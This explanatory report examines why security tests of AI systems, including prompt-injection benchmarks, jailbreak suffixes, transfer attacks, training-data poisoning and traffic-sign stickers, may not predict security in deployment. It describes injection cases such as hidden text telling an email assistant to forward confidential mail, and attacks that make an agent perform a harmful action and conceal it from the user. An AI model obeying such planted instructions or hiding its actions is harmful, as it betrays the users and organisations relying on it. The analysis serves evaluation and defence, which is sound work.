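# Why security tests of AI systems may not predict security in deployment

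## What a security evaluation measures and what it assumes

In a security evaluation of an AI system, a person or program plays the attacker and tries to make the system do something its owner would not want, such as leaking a file or sending money to a stranger. The evaluators count how often the attack succeeds. Developers publish these counts when they release a model, and customers consult them when deciding what to buy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), names business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. NIST also says that automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program runs and scores, "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

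Designers usually test a machine-learning system on data held back from what they collected during design. This assumes that the data the system receives in use will look much like the test data. Attackers deliberately break that assumption. For example, a spammer who finds that a filter catches a certain word will misspell the word. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) examines this problem in spam filters, biometric logins and network intrusion detectors. It argues that the designer has to describe a possible attacker, simulate what she would do, and measure the damage before anyone relies on the system.

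The result of a security evaluation depends on the simulation behind it. Evaluators usually attack a representative model inside a laboratory's own software. This model is chosen to stand for others of its kind, often because it is open or cheap to run. The attacker is also simulated, and may be a researcher, a script or another AI model. An organisation that reads the result wants to know how secure its own system is against the people who might really attack it.

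### The email assistant and its 1%

Suppose a company is about to give its staff an AI email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the mailbox, and drafts and sends replies. The vendor reports that 1% of the prompt injections in a benchmark succeeded against the assistant. What can the company conclude from this result?

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in content the AI system will read, hoping the system will obey it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an example that closely fits this company's case. A user asks Claude to go through recent mail and draft replies to meeting requests. One message looks like a business enquiry but also contains an instruction, in white text the user can't see, to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting any replies.

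The assistant is an agent, an AI model that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that agents are harder to evaluate because they work over many turns, change their environment and adapt to what they find. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, permissions and checks. Usage varies, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, call this software the scaffold and use "evaluation harness" for the system that runs and grades a test.

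The system under test is exactly what the evaluators attacked: the model and whatever software, settings and permissions they attached to it. A model's name does not identify it. In November 2025 Anthropic published results for its Chrome browser extension in which attacks on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. Those are three systems under test with one model inside them. (Anthropic added that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".)

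The company also needs the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The vendor's 1% might be right under a threat model in which a stranger can send the company one email and never sees what the assistant does with it. It might be far too low if the attacker is another customer of the vendor, who can spend all week testing different wordings on her own copy of the assistant.

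AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, simulates banking, Slack, travel and office workspaces. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), each run pairs a legitimate user task with an injected task. The agent encounters the injection while using the provided tools to work on the user's task. A program then checks the state of the simulated workspace and the record of tool calls to determine whether the agent completed the attacker's task.

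The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by a total, but evaluations differ in what they count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that despite its name the figure usually gives the share of attack *goals* met, and that researchers differ on how many tries they allow per goal. They examine a published comparison of two jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse) in which the new method scored 89% and the old one 31%. The new method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and selected the most promising, while the old one generated only one. The difference in scores is therefore little evidence of which attack is better.

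The vendor's 1% has the same ambiguity. It could mean that one injected email in a hundred worked, or that the attacker succeeded on one task in a hundred after trying many emails on each. An assistant with the second result is much more secure. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A vendor could present any of these figures as the attack success rate in a sales document.

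### Internal and external validity

Even if the vendor has explained what it counted, the test's internal and external validity remain in doubt. Kirgis and colleagues take these social science terms from Campbell and Stanley's 1963 work on research design and apply them to agents. A test has internal validity if its score reflects what it is meant to measure. It has external validity if the result holds outside the test conditions, in this case in the company's own mailboxes.

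Internal validity can fail simply because some of the "attacks" are not attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering only one of the ten requests under "Political Activities" would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Answering the other nine may be acceptable, but it still raises a system's attack success rate.

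The judge is another weak point, since in many tests a second AI model decides whether each attack succeeded. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the score to expect, for the simple case of one response per attack and a judge that errs at constant rates, as

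expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. One system scores 60% because the judge's errors on it are mostly false positives, and the other scores 46% because they are mostly misses. When the true rate is low, false positives matter most. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless run in a hundred would report a rate of about 1% for an email assistant that no attack had breached. Judges also miss real compromises. In *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark for agents, the AI judge counted fewer compromises than human reviewers did in a check of 219 items.

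AgentDojo's method of inspecting the workspace avoids some of this, but it detects only the harms that its checks cover. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that help run computer networks, measures whether the agent executed an unsafe action. The paper lists as a limitation that a model which passes could still mislead the engineer with a poor diagnosis.

Broken tools can make an AI agent look safer in a security test, an effect with no counterpart in tests of skill. Kirgis and colleagues cite benchmarks where tool errors cause more than half of the failed tasks. Such errors make an agent look less able than it is when the task is the user's, but safer when the task is the attacker's, because an assistant whose "forward" button is broken cannot forward confidential mail to an attacker.

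Even a faultless measurement may lack external validity, meaning that its result may not hold outside the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) gives the example of a mathematics benchmark, where a score may support the claim that a model can do maths tests without supporting the claim that it can reason. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared fifteen detectors, programs that scan text for prompt injections, and found that their rankings on one benchmark were a poor guide to their rankings on others. The detector that ranked first on the BIPIA benchmark had trained on BIPIA's own inputs, and it missed nearly every injection in another benchmark, AgentDojo. A buyer who relied on the BIPIA ranking would have chosen a detector that was nearly useless for agents like those in AgentDojo.

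Kirgis and colleagues note that whether a flaw counts as internal or external depends on what the vendor claims. Suppose the evaluators tested the assistant with its spam filter off, and 1% of attacks succeeded. If the vendor presents that as the rate for the finished product, the test measured the wrong thing. The test may be sound if the vendor claims the rate only for the agent without the filter, but the company must then work out what the filter changes.

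### Five things a result depends on

*ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) examines why an agent that defends one computer network well does badly on the next. It describes the conditions of every evaluation as a combination of five parts, ⟨A, E, O, π, P⟩: the attack intent, the environment, the observations that the environment gives the defender, the agent, and the policy or set of rules that the agent must obey. In this framework, how well an agent defends depends on all five together. In the paper's experiment, a change in the format of the logs was enough to spoil one agent's results, even though the attack stayed the same.

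An email assistant is in a different position, because it is itself the target. The five parts still apply, with some changes of meaning.

| Part | In ARENA, where the agent defends a network | For an email assistant under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack intent (A) | A documented intrusion campaign, described independently of any particular machine | The attacker's whole threat model: goal, knowledge, access, number of attempts |
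| Environment (E) | The machines, services and logging tools that the intruder enters | The mailbox and its contents, connected software, the people nearby |
| Observations (O) | The logs that the agent can read | What the assistant and its filters can read: message text, hidden text, sender details |
| Agent (π) | The defending agent | The model and its harness |
| Rules (P) | For example, collect evidence before isolating a production server | For example, ask the user before sending mail outside the company |

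Barbieri and colleagues call the environment the "System Under Test" because their intruder breaks into it. For an email assistant, the term refers instead to the assistant together with its harness and permissions.

A deeper difference is that the logs in ARENA are evidence of an attack happening elsewhere, while the email assistant reads the attack itself. The attacker writes part of O, and the message that might give her away is also the one that carries out the attack. Barbieri and colleagues isolate the effect of the network by varying it while keeping the campaign the same. An attack on an email assistant is hard to hold constant in this way, because the attacker will change her wording when the assistant changes. A test that replays the same injections against a new version may therefore measure only how well that version resists old attacks. ARENA's design does provide for injections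 aimed at the defending agent, and scores them separately from how well the agent's skills transfer.

The list is most useful as a set of questions for the vendor, and good benchmark papers already answer most of them. *INFUSE* discloses that its 56 attacks are hand-written and mostly do not adapt to the model being tested (A), and that stolen data in its sandbox goes to a dead-end address (E). It also discloses that all tasks and attacks are in English (A and O) and that the full set of tests ran on a single harness, Mini-SWE-Agent (π). It notes that its successful thefts might not work in a real company, depending on that company's controls over outgoing traffic, which belong partly to E and partly to P. If a vendor cannot provide this information about its 1%, the company cannot tell which conditions the figure applies to.

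### What successes and failures prove

If the company runs the vendor's benchmark itself and no attack succeeds, it learns less than it would have from a single successful attack.

As *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains, calling a system secure means claiming that something bad will never happen to it. A single breach would refute that claim, but no period without one can confirm it, because the breach may simply not have happened yet. Herley mentions that he had used a six-letter, lower-case password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. That record doesn't show whether the password was good enough or whether nobody had tried to guess it.

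A failed attack on the email assistant therefore shows only that this attacker failed with these attempts under these conditions. A model can have a weakness even when every attack in a test fails, as Anthropic's tests of its browser agent show. In Anthropic's original evaluation for the agent, no attack succeeded against the later model Claude Opus 5, even with the extra safeguards switched off. Anthropic then retired that test for one with stronger attacks from professional testers. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 3.8% of the attacks that reached the model in the new test succeeded, again without the extra safeguards.

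A successful attack is better evidence, provided that the judge did not count it as a success by mistake. It proves, without statistics, that the tested system has a weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of adversarial testing as an "existence proof" and criticize the rates instead. But the proof applies only to the system that the evaluators attacked. If an assistant forwards confidential mail to an outside address in a benchmark run, that does not show that the company's assistant would do the same, because the company's assistant may be unable to send mail to outside addresses.

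A security evaluation also doesn't show that anyone will try the attack. Herley objects to a habit in computer security of treating what an attacker *can* do as what she *will* do. If designers wrongly assume that an attacker cannot do something, a breach exposes their mistake. If they guard against something she never does, nothing exposes it, and the precaution stays for good. An evaluation that assumes too strong an attacker will therefore keep looking prudent.

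A security test can overstate or understate the risk. The 1.4% attack success rate that Anthropic published for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 now looks too low. On a newer test, attacks on the same model with the best safeguards from that month succeeded 16.7% of the time. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic had also turned on the model's extended thinking and changed the grader. But the new grading produces fewer false positives, so if anything it should have lowered the figure.

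A test can also overstate the risk. VentureBeat, drawing on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document of test results that Anthropic issues with a model), reports that one kind of injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a system where the model operates a graphical interface, with extended thinking on, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. Neither figure included extra safeguards. A firm that judged the coding tool by the graphical figure would reject it over attacks that failed every time in the coding test. The reverse mistake would lead the firm to release a graphical system in which more than one attempt in six succeeds. The email assistant is neither of these systems, and the company cannot tell whether 1% is too high or too low until it knows which one its vendor's test resembled.

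## Whether a result on one model holds for another

Suppose the email assistant's vendor measured its 1% on a different model from the one the company will use. The vendor might have tested an open model because it was cheap to run, or replaced the model after the test. In either case, the 1% may not hold for the company's model.

An attack transfers if it succeeds on a system other than the one its author developed it on. Transfer describes single attacks, but the company wants to know whether the success rate measured on the tested model holds for its own model. Two models could each be vulnerable to 1% of the injections in a benchmark without any injection succeeding on both. Or every injection that succeeds on the tested model might also succeed on the company's model, and that model might have further weaknesses, in which case 1% would underestimate its rate.

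### Why attacks transfer

Researchers understand transfer best in classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. An attacker who wants to get a malicious app past a malware detector usually can't see inside it. But she can train her own detector, called a surrogate model, find a change to the app that fools the surrogate, and then try the altered app on the real detector. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out when this should succeed.

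Their account uses a model's loss, a number that is higher the more wrong the model is about an input. The gradient of the loss is an arrow that points in the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest, and its length gives how fast. The attacker moves the input as far as she is allowed in the direction of her surrogate's gradient. If the change is small enough for the loss to behave like a straight line, the target's loss rises by

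Δℓ ≈ ε × S × R, where S = ‖∇ℓ‖ and R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ ‖∇ℓ‖).

Here ℓ is the target's loss, Δℓ is the increase in that loss, ε is the distance the attacker may move the input, and ∇ℓ and ∇ℓ̂ are the gradients of the target and the surrogate. S is the length of the target's gradient. R measures how closely the two gradients align, as the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the angle is greater than 90 degrees. An attacker who can inspect the target gets R = 1, and so the largest possible increase in loss, ε × S.

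Suppose an input has two features and ε = 0.1. The target's gradient is (3, 4), so S = √(9 + 16) = 5, and an attacker who could see it would raise the loss by 0.5. An attacker who has only a surrogate with gradient (10, 0) would move the input by (0.1, 0), which raises the surrogate's loss by 1 and the target's by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The formula gives the same result, since R = 0.6 and 0.1 × 5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the surrogate's gradient were (4, −3), R would be 0 and the attack would not change the target's loss.

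If the surrogate's gradient shrinks from (10, 0) to (0.1, 0), the best attack on it raises its loss by only 0.01, so it would look very secure in a test. But the attacker still makes the same move, (0.1, 0), and the target's loss still rises by 0.3. This is a problem for anyone who tests a representative model in place of the real one, because the length of a model's gradient largely determines how badly that model does under attack but doesn't affect how much the same attack harms another model.

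Demontis and colleagues add a factor missing from the formula, how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a fresh sample of similar data. If the loss would change a lot, the attack probably exploits a quirk of one training run and won't work on other models.

One study tested how well attacks built on one model, the surrogate, worked against another, the target. It used several kinds of classifier that told handwritten 8s from 9s. The surrogate and target each learned from 5,900 images, with none in common. Attacks transferred better when the two models' gradients were better aligned. Simpler, smoother surrogates produced better attacks on average, and did about as well when the attacker had only a fifth of the training data. Experiments on Android malware detectors mostly agreed, except for random forests, which combine many decision trees. These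 were easily fooled by attacks that slightly changed nearly every pixel of a digit, but held up well against the malware attacks, which altered only a few features of an app.

The theory applies only loosely to the email assistant. An attacker can't change the words of an email by a tenth of a unit, and an injection is usually a whole new passage rather than a small change to the input. She also can't calculate R for a model she can't inspect.

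### When the attacker has to guess

In the digit experiments, the attacker drew her data from the same collection as the target. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) had tried to attack the online services of large technology companies, but didn't know how to train a surrogate because they knew neither the victim's data nor its design. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* presents their framework, named after the things an attacker must guess: the dataset source, the model architecture (the design of the network) and the balance (the share of training examples in each class). Attacker and victim can match or differ on each, which makes eight cases, from C1, where everything matches and the attacker in effect has the victim's model, to C8, where nothing does. Outside C1, an attacker doesn't know which case she is in.

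To test these cases, they collected pictures from Bing and Google for three tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women). They trained 72 models with three architectures and four class balances, and ran about 13,000 tests. Architecture mattered most. Gradient-based attacks worked far better when the attacker's and victim's models had the same architecture, and nearly failed when they didn't. When the architectures differed, crude alterations such as a black square over part of the picture often worked better than the gradient-based attacks. Class balance also mattered. When one class made up only 20% of the victim's training data, the attacker could easily disguise pictures of that class as the other, but disguising the larger class as the smaller one was very hard. The effect of the data's source was less clear.

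Alecci and colleagues describe their tasks, two-way choices between everyday pictures, as somewhat toy-like. They also dispute Demontis and colleagues' finding that simple surrogates are best. The disagreement is weaker than it looks, because Alecci and colleagues compare the parameter counts of different architectures, while Demontis and colleagues compare complexity only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

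In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four real services, Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They took 200 photographs for each of two tasks, recognising objects and judging gender from faces, and altered them using 180 combinations of surrogate model and attack method. On object recognition, the average attack made Aliyun miss the right label about 6% of the time, AWS 7%, Baidu 19% and Google 23%. They warn against reading this as a ranking, because they matched the services' labels by hand and set different confidence thresholds. The figures also describe the services only as they were at the time. Mao and colleagues checked six conclusions from earlier laboratory work as well, and found that one held up on the real services, two held in part and three failed.

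Mao and colleagues found that no surrogate architecture was best overall, though in some of their experiments surrogates of medium depth did better than both shallower and deeper ones. Surrogates pretrained on a large public image collection were about five percentage points more accurate, and so presumably more like the commercial models. On images of objects, these surrogates produced worse attacks when any wrong label would do, but better ones when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. Mao and colleagues conclude that similarity between models is hard to define. This is a concern for evaluators who pick a representative model because it scores about as well as the real one.

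On the object task, the target service mattered most, accounting for about 65% of the variation in how often attacks caused a miss. Adding how the attacker trained her surrogate model raised this only to 66%, and adding the attack method raised it to 90%. The target mattered much less in the gender task. Services that were more accurate on unaltered pictures were not consistently more resistant to attack.

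### Suffixes that cross between chatbots

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied the surrogate method to chatbots. They used the gradients of small open models to find suffixes, strings of apparent gibberish that made a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Suffixes found using the open Vicuna models also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers couldn't see. They worked much better on OpenAI's GPT models than on Anthropic's Claude, perhaps because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output. If so, this was one of the DUMB cases more favorable to the attacker, since the surrogate's training data was related to the victim's.

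It isn't obvious why gibberish that works as an attack on one model should also work on another. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) tentatively suggests that the gibberish has meaning for the model. The triggers it examined were closest to the hostile text used to train them and to other text with a similar meaning. The paper still treats transfer between models as an open problem.

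In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested optimised triggers on 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently between models. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were very hard to break, even with triggers optimised on those same models. Models trained only to imitate good answers refused plain harmful requests, but the triggers broke them easily.

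The two results are compatible. The 2023 work showed that some suffixes transfer to some other models, which is enough for an attacker. An evaluator who wants to use results on one model to predict results on another needs suffixes to transfer reliably, and in the later test they did not.

### A public prompt injection competition

The newest large body of evidence concerns prompt injections written by people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition that Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, excluding duplicates. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

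In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as email or shopping software. In 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface. In one scenario, which could have come from the company's own mailbox, a user asks the assistant to check for urgent mail, and the attacker controls part of a marketing email that the assistant reads. To succeed, the injection must get the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

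In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply. A program checked for the action, and an AI judge scored the concealment. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the AI judge. The organisers took the judge's pass mark from earlier competitions and didn't tune it on this data.

The attack success rate, meaning the share of all attempts that succeeded, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other ways of counting give higher figures. Participants chose which attempts to send for judging, and about 12.8% of the 67,634 they sent succeeded. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that count towards the final results (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

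Even which settings were most vulnerable differed between models. Across the whole competition, attacks succeeded most often in the tool scenarios (4.82% of attempts), followed by the graphical ones (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). But Opus 4.5 was weaker with graphical interfaces (1.1%) than with tools (0.6%). A company that used the overall pattern to decide where to let an Opus-based agent work would have wrongly concluded that it was safer with graphical interfaces than with tools.

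The conditions favoured the attackers in some respects. They could see the conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but they had only one turn to cause it. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off their filters, so the rates are for models without some of the protection customers would normally get. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and warn against treating them as a measure of security in real deployments.

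To study transfer, they took 2,679 of the successful attacks, at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and reran them on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on the direction of transfer.

| Model that the attacks had first beaten | Attacks in the set | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
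| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, while simpler tricks work on weak models. A simpler explanation is that attacks differ in strength and models in resistance, so an attack that beats the toughest model beats most others. That doesn't fully fit the results either, because more than half of the Opus attacks failed on at least one weaker model. But reruns are noisy, and many attacks failed when repeated on the same model they had beaten. The rerun success rate for the Claude and GPT models was only "at least 50%". Compared with that, success rates of 44% to 81% on other models are remarkably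 high.

The exact range is uncertain. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and a few people may have written many of them, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have inflated transfer. One person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation and included a fake control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

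### Testing on a weak open model

Suppose the company collects injections that beat Qwen3 VL, an open model, and replays them on an assistant built on Opus 4.5. If the competition is a guide, all of them will fail, and the company will record a success rate of 0%. This would show only that these attacks, which were good enough to beat a weaker model, don't work on a stronger one. The company might wrongly conclude that its assistant is immune, when people who attacked Opus 4.5 directly succeeded in more than a third of the scenarios.

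Public collections of attacks can make a model look more secure than it is. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 of the attacks that succeeded against Qwen, choosing only ones that had worked on none of the closed models. They share attacks on each closed model with its developer, give the full data to the two government institutes, and will run the full benchmark for others on request. Limiting publication in this way is a sensible precaution against misuse. But a company that runs the public set on an assistant built on one of those closed models should expect the attacks to fail, because the set excludes any that had worked on that model.

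The opposite error is to assume that a strong model will fail as often as a weak one. The full set of 2,679 attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5. An organisation that judged AI agents by the Qwen3 VL figure might reject a product built on Opus 4.5 for weaknesses it mostly doesn't have.

The risk is greater when a vendor tests its strongest model but serves customers a cheaper one. An attacker can expect many of the rare injections that beat the strong model to work on the cheaper one, which will also fall to simpler injections that the strong model resisted. If an evaluator has to use a stand-in, the competition results favor a robust one, because the attacks that beat it are more likely to work on other models. Those attacks are hard to find, as about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 produced roughly 60 successes.

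### From small models to large ones

Testing small models and extrapolating to larger ones would be cheaper, and results within one model family suggest this could work. In the competition, attacks succeeded on 1.3% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three.

The pattern nearly disappears across developers. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak negative correlation (r = −0.31) that could easily be due to chance with so few models (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but 8.5% of attack attempts succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. As an earlier competition also found, the developer's training methods seem to matter more than capability, which is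 only a rough proxy for size.

The evidence about size itself is better for a different attack, data poisoning, in which the attacker plants documents in a model's training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. They mixed in documents designed to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

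In the poisoning experiment, 250 documents were enough for both the smallest model and the largest. Many people had assumed that a poisoner needs to control a fixed share of the training data, in which case the largest model should have needed more than 5,000. An evaluator who tested only the small model and carried over the percentage would therefore have underestimated the risk to the large one. Carrying over the number of documents would have given the right answer, but a test at one size can't show which of the two stays constant. The experiment also covered only a simple behaviour and models of up to 13 billion parameters. The result may hold for far larger models, but they weren't tested. It is also little evidence about prompt injection, which doesn't involve changing the training data.

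### Defences on a different base model

A company might also hope to carry over a defence that worked well on someone else's model. SecAlign 70B, one of the 13 models in the competition, offers a partial test of this. Meta built it by training one of its open Llama models specifically to resist prompt injection. Attacks still succeeded against it more often than against the Claude and GPT models. The competition didn't include the same Llama model without this training, so the result doesn't show whether the training helped. A defence can greatly improve a model and still leave it more vulnerable than one that was more resistant to begin with or was trained differently.

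In their study of how attacks transfer between models, Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, a training technique that keeps a model simple, shortens the input gradient and makes a classifier harder to fool. But they could use gradient length to rank models by vulnerability only within one learning algorithm. In their digit experiments, the classifier with the longest gradient was not the most vulnerable. A developer therefore can't assume that the same gradient length gives the same protection on different kinds of model.

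The benefit of filters and other safeguards outside the model may also differ between models. Anthropic's improved safeguards cut successful attacks on its browser agent with Opus 4.5 by about five-sixths. Different attacks get past a cheaper model, so the same safeguards might cut them by a different proportion. The cut could be larger if most of those attacks are simple tricks that a filter detects. It could be smaller if the filter misses injections that the cheaper model follows but Opus 4.5 would have ignored.

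## How the surrounding system changes the result

Suppose the vendor tested the right model but tested it alone. In the company's email assistant, that model runs inside a harness, with filters on its input, permission checks on its actions and perhaps other programs that decide what it reads. The model still has its weaknesses, but the attacker now has to get what she wants from the whole system, which may be much harder than fooling the model or no harder at all. The harness can also change which of two models is safer.

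### Stickers on traffic signs

Many new cars read traffic signs with a camera and display them to the driver. Since 2017, researchers have designed stickers and posters that make a sign-recognition model miss a real stop sign or detect one that isn't there, but they have tested these almost entirely on academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested them on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024).

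The researchers chose the three published sign-hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three, consulting the attacks' original researchers. They prepared each attack on two surrogate models and printed stickers for stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of the four cars tested, one recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, which made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They drove past the sign three times for each combination.

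The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the average success rate was 51.6% when the attacks moved from one academic model to another. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, had also fooled one unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

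Both successful attacks targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition. The original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1% for those two attacks, so the laboratory results understated the danger to this car and overstated it for the others. The 6.67% average also understates the danger to this car, since two of the six attacks on its stop-sign recognition worked on every run.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous, because they counted all the sales of five brands but tested one model from each of four brands.

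The 51.6% and the 6.67% also measure different things. Earlier researchers usually measured the share of camera frames in which the model missed the sign, averaged over a range of distances. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. A car can miss a sign in most frames and still display it in time, particularly if it stores the signs it has detected.

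### Hiding a sign and faking one

Wang and colleagues tested the cars' memory by parking each car, displaying a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, removing the sign for up to a minute and then driving past the spot. Three of the four cars acted as if the sign were still there until they had passed its location. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. Ordinary object tracking typically retains a detection for no more than about three seconds.

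Memory affects the two kinds of attack in opposite ways. To hide a sign from a car that remembers, the attacker must fool the model at every moment when it could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough for the car to store it. To fake a sign, she has to fool the model only once. Suppose there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

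chance of hiding the sign = pᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten moments has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of working at all ten. A faking attack that works 30% of the time at each moment has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of working at least once, which is all it needs. A test that averages over frames would score the hiding attack three times as high, even though the faking attack is nearly three times as likely to work on the car.

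The paper's own metrics use the same idea but allow the success rate to vary with distance. They divide the approach to the sign into n bands, with success rate fᵢ in band i:

hiding = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n), and faking = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n), where m = d/(v × t).

Here d is the distance at which the model normally starts to detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. If every band has the same success rate, these formulas reduce to the simpler ones above. The paper plots m from 2 to 5. At m = 5, an attack that works half the time at each moment has a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of faking one. Ten moments is also plausible, because a car approaching from 30 metres at 30 mph has that many if it can memorise a sign in about 0.22 seconds.

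Letting the success rate vary with distance matters because a low rate in one range can make a hiding attack fail. One of the three attacks succeeded in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, even when the attacker had full access to the model. Averaged over all distances, it succeeded in 56.8% of frames, but it scored only 6.6% on the new metric. When transferred to other academic models, the three attacks succeeded in 39.1% of frames on average but scored an average of 12.6% on the new metric, which is much closer to the results with the real cars.

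Both calculations assume that the moments are independent, which is unlikely. The sticker stays the same throughout the approach and the light barely changes, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If the moments were perfectly correlated, each attack would succeed as often over the whole approach as it does at a single moment, which is 90% of the time for hiding and 30% for faking. The true rates probably lie between these figures and the ones calculated assuming independence, so between 35% and 90% for hiding and between 30% and 97% for faking. The correlation may be strong, since every combination in the road tests gave the same result on all three runs.

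Memory also can't explain all the road test results. The car that forgot the sign within 20 seconds resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the two successful attacks fooled a car that does remember stop signs. So Wang and colleagues present memory as one possible major factor.

Speed may matter as well. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. By their formula, a car at that speed has six times as many chances to detect the sign as at 30 mph. If those chances are even partly independent, hiding attacks should work somewhat better on a real road than they did on the roof.

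The road tests covered only hiding attacks, which memory makes harder. One published design had both a hiding and a faking version, and the hiding version scored higher on the frame average. On the new metric, the transferred attack scored 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking. No one drove the four cars past the fake signs, so 64.2% is a prediction from academic models. But it is a good reason not to treat the 6.67% as evidence that the cars resist sign attacks in general.

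The same distinction applies to the email assistant. Suppose it summarises the inbox every hour and keeps listing an urgent message until the user deals with it. An injection meant to hide that message has to work every hour, while one meant to forward a confidential file has to work only once.

### Poisoning a model trained on many phones

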